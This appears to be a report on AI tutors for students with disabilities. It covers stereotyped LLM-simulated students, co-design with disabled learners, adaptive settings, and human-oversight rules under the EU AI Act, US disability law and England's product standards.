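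Asking the model about its symptoms is a poor check. A model told only "You are a student" scored 18.2 points on its own ratings, about the same as the students with moderate ADHD symptoms, but 4.4 on the observers' ratings.

A stable simulation could still be inaccurate. Five psychologists closely agreed with the AI observers on a sample of 20 texts, which suggests that the observers applied the rating scale properly. But Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues did not compare the simulated students with people who have ADHD, and they say their results don't establish that the simulations are realistic.

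### How a stereotype can approve the wrong tutor

To choose between two tutors for dyslexic students, a developer might test both on a language model told to act as a ten-year-old with dyslexia. One tutor reads word problems aloud and keeps the mathematics the same. The other switches to easier multiplication after wrong answers.

The model simulates dyslexia as weakness in mathematics. Reading the problem aloud doesn't help, because the model receives the same words either way and keeps getting the answers wrong. It starts getting them right when the other tutor makes the sums easier. The developer picks that tutor, and Callum spends the term on multiplication he already knows.

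If a language model with the same stereotype also evaluates the lessons, it may rate the easier sums as a good fit for the student. Adak and colleagues list this kind of circularity among five hazards of simulation, all of which make a tutor look better than it is.

A stereotype can also be flattering. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often describe children with Down syndrome as cheerful and affectionate. A simulated student who is always cheerful will never get annoyed with a tutor, so the test will miss whatever would annoy a real student.

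The researchers added a stereotype detector to their simulation. It scored 99% on sentences about Down syndrome, but the test set had only 34 of these. The researchers wrote 30 example sentences and used GPT-4 to generate 500 more from them, so the test sentences probably resembled the training ones. They also interviewed ten caregivers and professionals about the system, but none took part as a person with Down syndrome.

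*NeuroDivSim* (2026) presents simulation as a way for designers to reflect on their own assumptions rather than as a replacement for participants. A developer can also use a simulated student to check that a tutor gives one step at a time when asked, but finding out whether this helps requires real students.

### Disabled people as designers

In participatory design, the people who will use a tool help decide what it does. This gives them more influence than testing a finished product would, because by then the main decisions are hard to change.

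Involving disabled students in design and testing is far from standard practice. Rizvi reviewed studies of robots for autistic people and found that most had not involved autistic people in the design, and nearly a fifth had not included their perspectives at any stage. Leaving them out may lead to designs that don't suit them. Earlier research had found that autistic children prefer robots that don't look human, but only 13.9% of the studies used such robots. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*, a review of AI tools for web accessibility, found that researchers, students and developers often stood in for disabled users in tests.

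Some teams work with professionals instead of students. Special education practitioners helped shape and evaluate the software in *AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education* (2026), which creates short stories to help autistic children understand social situations. They steered the project towards these stories because they saw the greatest need there. Professionals know what many children have struggled with, but they may not notice what a particular child finds confusing or babyish.

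Children can take part in design if the sessions suit them. *Co-designing with neurodiverse children* (Ansari, 2026) describes work on a word-learning program with four children who had developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with understanding or using language. Design workshops usually depend on discussion, which these children find hardest. The researchers adjusted the activities based on how the children responded. Familiar story characters and video games worked well, as did activities that let the children contribute ideas directly. The project produced ideas for the program but did not measure whether the program taught children more words.

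*Designing accessible MOOCs to expand educational opportunities for persons with cognitive impairments* describes a French project in which students with cognitive impairments helped design new functions for Aïana, a player for online courses. The full design group had seven disabled people and 13 professionals. The finished player let users adjust its accessibility features to suit themselves. The team then used it to teach a real online course and studied how people with cognitive and other impairments managed.

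Sauzéon, Guitton and Cinquin, who created Aïana, report average satisfaction of 75% and say that learners felt competent and in control. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that learners learned more than they would have with an ordinary player. The course was about digital accessibility, so it may have attracted people who already knew how to adjust a player's accessibility settings. Aïana also plays lessons without assessing students' answers, so the study didn't test the decisions that cause most of the problems with AI tutors.

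### Adjustable settings or automatic detection

Aïana and SYNAPSE let users choose their own settings. Students can act on what they know about themselves and don't need a diagnosis, but they have to find the right setting and be willing to use it. Callum may not realize that other children read faster than he does, or he may avoid the read-aloud setting because his friends would notice. Mislevy and colleagues cite evidence that students sometimes choose options that put them at a disadvantage.

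Software could instead try to detect a disability from a student's behaviour. Suppose a detector finds 80% of dyslexic students and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In a school of 1,000 students, 50 of them dyslexic, it would flag 135 students, 95 of whom would not be dyslexic.

The harm depends on what the tutor does next. If it offers to read questions aloud, the 95 misidentified students can decline and lose a few seconds. If it gives them easier lessons, they learn less mathematics, and so do the 40 dyslexic students it correctly identified.

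The tutor may not need to detect dyslexia. It could read some of Callum's word problems aloud, leave others in print, and compare his results. Because only the format changes, better results with read-aloud would suggest that his difficulty is with reading rather than multiplication. The comparison would need more than a few questions, because even nine out of ten correct with read-aloud and five out of ten without could be chance (*p* = 0.14).

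Besides providing visible settings, SYNAPSE infers a student's attention, mental load and emotional state and passes these signals to the AI tutor so that it can adjust the length and complexity of its replies. A student can see that the dyslexia font is on, but may not know that the tutor has simplified an explanation because the signals suggested overload.

Tucker proposes a similar mixture in Getting Smart. He wants students to have a menu of formats without needing a formal IEP, and teachers to be able to override the software. But he also favours "stealth" assessment that runs in the background of ordinary classroom tools. Students and teachers will find it hard to challenge a judgement if they don't know when the software made it.

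Williams and colleagues propose loading settings from a student's IEP, which would spare teachers and students some of the work. To reduce the risk of stereotyping, the school could send only the settings. The instruction "read questions aloud, no time limit" is enough for a tutor to help Callum, and the word "dyslexic" never reaches a language model. He should still be able to change the settings, because his plan may be a year old or wrong.

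### When a design for one student hinders another

A change that helps one group of students can hinder another, which is a serious objection to designing a tutor around any single disability. Mislevy and colleagues give an example, though they don't present it as a problem. They revised a question about a cyclist's speed to say who was riding and for how long, so that it would be more concrete and engaging. The extra detail may help a student whose attention wanders, but it gives Callum more to read.

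The same conflict can arise in SYNAPSE, which offers encouragement when a student has been inactive for a while. This could bring a distracted student back to the task, but it could also interrupt Imran while he is thinking.

Making such features optional solves part of the problem. Imran can turn off the encouragement, and a tutor can keep the cyclist's details behind a link. But students have to find and understand each option, and 18 of them could distract a student with ADHD. Some people in the SYNAPSE pilot had trouble finding parts of the interface, which the developers then changed. A few good defaults, chosen with the student and easy to change, would probably work better than a long menu.

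Developers need to test changes with more than one group of disabled students. Read-aloud that starts automatically, for instance, may help a dyslexic student but talk over another student's screen reader. A pilot with only dyslexic students would miss this problem.

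## Laws and guidance on human oversight

Suppose Sam's school sorts its second-graders into three reading groups by their scores in the reading tutor. The software misrecognizes his speech because of his articulation disorder and recommends the lowest group, and his teacher agrees. Whether the school has broken any rule depends on where Sam lives and how significant a decision group placement is under local law.

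### Which school software the EU treats as high-risk

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. In education, these are systems that decide admissions or assign students to programmes, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a student should receive, or monitor tests for cheating. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of each. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) predicted a final version by the end of 2026.

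For learning outcomes, the Commission separates assessment that counts towards a grade or qualification from assessment that only guides learning. Software used only for assessment that guides learning is not high-risk. The table gives some of the draft's examples.

| What the software does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Adjusts the difficulty of exercises to a student's performance | No |
| Supports dyslexic, autistic or ADHD students with read-aloud, extra time or a different pace, and informs the teacher | No |
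| Gives feedback on reading to the student only | No |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that the teacher uses for final grades | Yes |
| Recommends beginner, intermediate or advanced classes for new students | Yes |
| Recommends a placement and level of support for a student with SEN | Yes |

The Commission reasons that AI tutors support learning without making final decisions about a student's education. Applying all the high-risk duties to every change of exercise would be excessive. But Callum's demotion was one such change, and it had effects well beyond the next exercise. AI tutors also tend to act immediately, while placement tools usually make a recommendation to staff. The Act's oversight rules may therefore not cover the software that most often acts without human involvement.

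The draft isn't entirely consistent on this point. It lists recommending remedial modules as one purpose of evaluating learning outcomes, but excludes tutors that adapt the difficulty.

Sam's reading group falls somewhere between the examples. His tutor reports to the teacher as well as to him, but it sorts children within a class, not between classes. Whether the tutor counts as high-risk also depends on the purpose the vendor intends. The Act treats anyone who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one as its provider. If the vendor sells the tutor only for practice and the school uses its scores for placement, the school could therefore take on the vendor's legal duties, which few schools could meet.

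The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is classified as high-risk, so a vendor can't avoid that category by having a teacher approve the result. Systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but not if they profile people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics or behaviour.

One of the draft's examples is hard to reconcile with that limit. A human proctor notices that a student keeps looking away from the screen, and asks an AI system whether this matches known patterns of cheating. The European Commission considers this system exempt because it only refines a judgement a person has already made. If the student were Imran, who looks at the floor to concentrate, the software could confirm the proctor's mistaken suspicion.

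### What the oversight article requires

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

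Article 26 requires schools to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

In Sam's case, authority is easy to provide because his teacher can move him to another group. Competence is harder to provide because she needs to know that the tutor mishears some children and recognize when it does, which may take a speech therapist's help. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of checks or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A school could train the class teacher for an afternoon, name her as the overseer and still miss most of the mistakes. The Greek grading experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias may not help much either.

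Schools must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The useful explanation for Sam's parents would be that his reading score depends on software recognizing his speech.

### When the EU duties start

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, which became law in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect six days before the original deadline. The high-risk duties for educational uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards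 and on countries that were slow to set up supervisory authorities.

A vendor that has lawfully sold at least one copy of an AI tutor before the deadline can keep selling that tutor without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which would probably include tutors for state schools. Vendors such as Amira Learning retrain their models from time to time, and it isn't clear when retraining would count as a significant change.

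The July law also changed two rules that apply to ordinary tutors. Schools and vendors must take steps to help their staff understand AI, taking into account the people they use it on, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The other change could make it easier to audit AI tutors for disability bias. EU law gives special protection to health information, including information about disabilities. It now allows vendors and schools to use this information to check AI systems that aren't high-risk for bias, but doesn't require these checks. The use must be strictly necessary, and is allowed only if synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't be enough. Vendors and schools must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. They also can't pass it to other parties, which could make an audit difficult when the school holds the diagnoses and the vendor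 holds the logs.

### What US disability law requires

Three US laws could apply to Sam. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) entitles children who need special education to a free and appropriate education, set out in an IEP. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bans disability discrimination in any programme that receives federal money. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bans it in public services generally, including public schools. A school has the same duties under these laws whether a person or software produced a score.

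The rule most relevant to Sam predates his AI tutor by decades. When a school evaluates a child with impaired speaking skills, the regulations under both IDEA and Section 504 require the results to reflect the child's ability or achievement rather than the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure speaking. Sam's score combines his reading with his pronunciation, so it would be a poor basis for an evaluation. IDEA also prohibits schools from relying on a single measure to decide whether a child has a disability or what programme the child needs. A team that includes the parents makes those decisions for each child individually.

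However, these rules apply to evaluations, and choosing a reading group may not be one. Under IDEA's regulations, screening by a teacher or specialist to choose teaching strategies is separate from evaluation and doesn't require parental consent. Schools must give parents written notice before they change a disabled child's "educational placement", but moving a child between groups in the same classroom usually doesn't count as such a change. The school can therefore use the same score to put Sam in the lowest group with few formalities, although it couldn't use the score alone to decide that he has a reading disability.

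The general bans on discrimination still cover the reading group. ADA regulations also require schools to communicate as effectively with people who have speech disabilities as with others. This requirement could arguably apply to software that mishears a child, but it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

Schools also have to look for children with disabilities whom nobody has diagnosed. If a student reads aloud well to a teacher but the software scores the student's reading poorly, the difference may be the first sign of a speech disorder, and the school should consider an evaluation.

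### The web accessibility rule

In 2024 the US Justice Department adopted a rule under the ADA that requires the websites and apps of state and local governments, including public schools, to meet version 2.1, level AA, of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. The requirement applies even when a contractor supplies the software. The rule originally gave public bodies serving at least 50,000 people until April 2026 and smaller ones until April 2027. In 2026 the department moved to postpone both dates by a year, so a district should confirm its current deadline before writing it into a contract. The ADA's general duties apply in the meantime.

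The rule would help Ruth much more than Sam. It covers the unlabelled buttons, silent updates and mouse-only exercises that can stop her from using a tutor. But none of the guidelines' criteria measures how accurately software recognizes speech, so a tutor could meet all of them and still mishear Sam. A district that wants to protect him has to ask the vendor for false rejection rates separately.

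### Federal guidance and enforcement

The US Education Department's Office for Civil Rights published guidance in November 2024 on how schools' use of AI could break discrimination law. A 2023 executive order had called for guidance on nondiscriminatory AI in education, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. It isn't clear whether the department still relies on the guidance. The Educating All Learners Alliance names the revoked order among the federal frameworks behind its 2026 brief. If the department withdrew the guidance, schools would lose its worked examples, but their duties under Section 504 and the ADA wouldn't change.

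Federal enforcement has weakened. The U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights investigates discrimination complaints against schools, and in March 2025 the department moved to close seven of the office's 12 regional offices. Families seem to be turning to the states instead. *Special education state complaints jump nearly 50%* (Arundel, 2026) reports that written special education complaints in 31 surveyed states rose from 7,907 in the 2024–25 school year to 11,523 in 2025–26. The two associations that ran the survey think the federal office's reduced capacity may be one cause. The figures don't show how many complaints involved software.

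Anyone can file a state complaint for free, and the state must investigate it, whereas a formal hearing usually requires a lawyer. But state complaints concern IDEA, and Sam may have a stronger claim about the reading group under Section 504 or the ADA. Free complaints under those laws go to the federal office that has lost capacity.

Families can also sue. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that students claiming disability discrimination don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than other disabled people. To win damages, though, they generally have to show that the school acted with at least deliberate indifference, and a school that never noticed the AI tutor's mistake can argue that it wasn't indifferent. Telling the school about the problem in writing would make that defence harder.

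### England's product standards

The Department for Education's product safety standards for England, *Generative AI* (2026), set out what schools should expect from suppliers. A supplier should state whether its product is for students with SEN, support its claims with evidence, test with a diverse and realistic range of users, and have a formal process for safety complaints. The standards don't require separate results for disabled students, so a supplier could include three children with speech disorders in its tests without reporting their results.

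None of the standards requires a person to check a mark, a reading level or a change of group. The standards do give teachers some specific powers. For example, teachers can override a time limit if they record the reason, which would help Callum if a session ended while he was still reading. The standards apply only to generative AI, so they may not cover a reading tutor that recognizes and scores speech without generating anything.

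Some of the standards could lead products to wrongly flag students with SEN. Under the standards, products should detect and report when students let the software do their thinking. The listed signs include pasting text into an answer box and accepting a long autocomplete suggestion. A student with dyslexia might paste in an answer dictated in another program, or use word prediction, as an accommodation. Products should also watch for repeated greetings and reluctance to end a session as possible signs of emotional dependence. An autistic student might do both out of routine and be named in a safeguarding report.

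A sensible supplier would let a teacher record that pasting is part of how Leila normally works. Under the *Generative AI* standards, content filtering should take account of SEN, but the standards include no such adjustment for these two checks.

The government also announced in January 2026 that it would develop AI tutoring tools for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils in years 9 to 11 (roughly ages 13 to 16), and that it aimed to have the tools in schools by the end of 2027. In English schools, "disadvantaged" normally refers to family income or time in care. Many of these pupils also have SEN, but a trial that reported only the average effect on disadvantaged pupils would not show whether the tools worked for those with dyslexia or a speech disorder.

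### What unions and disability groups ask for

Teachers' unions and disability groups want people to stay in charge, but they differ in how precisely they define that role. *Keeping humanity at the center*, a blog post on the website of Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, presents five principles from the National Education Association, the largest US teachers' union. Under these principles, educators rather than algorithms should guide how schools use technology, and disabled students, educators and families should lead the design and evaluation of AI tools. The post also cites a CDT finding that 57% of students with an individual plan feel less connected to their teacher when they use AI in class.

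These principles support the co-design projects described earlier, but they don't specify who at a school should check Sam's score or how often. The Educating All Learners Alliance is more specific in the second version of its brief, dated April 2026. It wants states to require that people make the final decisions about disabled students' placement, services, accommodations and discipline, with input from parents. It also wants qualified professionals and IEP teams to review AI recommendations about interventions, which could include a reading group.

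Sam's teacher made the final decision herself, so requiring a person to make it would not have helped him. She agreed with the software because she had no reason to doubt the score. She needed to know how often the tutor is wrong about children like Sam. The brief addresses this more directly in its advice on buying software, which is that districts should demand "model cards", documents in which vendors disclose a system's limitations, intended uses and possible biases. A candid vendor might state in the card for Sam's tutor that nobody had tested the software on children with speech disorders.

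The brief also recommends involving special education directors and families in choosing AI tools instead of leaving the choice to technology staff. In one Indiana district that used chatbots to support high-school students in special education, the technology team unexpectedly switched off a tool. Special education staff would have been more likely to know who depended on it.

The brief's definition of human oversight is unusual because it gives students, as well as educators, the final authority to interpret or override the AI's output. Article 14 gives that power to whoever the school puts in charge. A second-grader can't be responsible for his own reading level, but an AI tutor could let Sam press a button when he thinks it misheard him, and send those words to his teacher first.

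### Contesting Sam's reading group

For each set of rules, the table shows who would have to notice the mistake, who could overrule it, and what Sam's parents could do, assuming he attends a state-funded school.

| Where Sam lives | Who must notice | Who can overrule | How his parents can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, before December 2027 | Nobody under the AI Act's high-risk rules | His teacher | Complain to the school, or use data protection or discrimination law |
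| EU, after that, if the tutor is high-risk | The person the school assigns to oversee it | That person | Also ask for an explanation, or complain to the authority that enforces the Act |
| US, without an IEP | Nobody in particular, though the school must look for undiagnosed disabilities | His teacher | Request an evaluation, or file a discrimination complaint |
| US, with an IEP | The staff who carry out and review his plan | His teacher or the IEP team | Also request an IEP meeting, file a state complaint or seek a hearing |
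| England | Nobody under the product standards, though the school must make reasonable adjustments for disabled pupils | His teacher | Complain to the school, or bring a disability discrimination claim to a tribunal |

Sam's parents may not know that there is anything to contest, because a teacher may tell them that he is in the lowest group without mentioning that software recommended it. The EU's duty to inform people will help only if the AI tutor counts as high-risk. The Educating All Learners Alliance advises US parents to ask which AI tools the school uses and how those tools fit their child's IEP or 504 plan.

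EU data protection law may offer another route before 2027. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person, and lets that person ask for a human to reconsider. The school would reply that Sam's teacher made the decision, but his parents could cite a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. They could argue the same about a reading score that the teacher always follows, although they would still have to show that a reading group affects Sam significantly.

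In the United States, parents who disagree with a school's evaluation can ask for an independent one at public expense. If the school treats the tutor's score as routine screening, there is no evaluation to disagree with, so parents would have to request one first. They also have a right to see their child's education records, which may include the recording and the software's marks.

The recording would be their best evidence. If a speech therapist listens to it and finds that the software undercounted Sam's correct words, the teacher can move him the same day, without anyone settling which law applies. If the school keeps no recordings, Sam can read a new passage aloud to someone who understands his speech.
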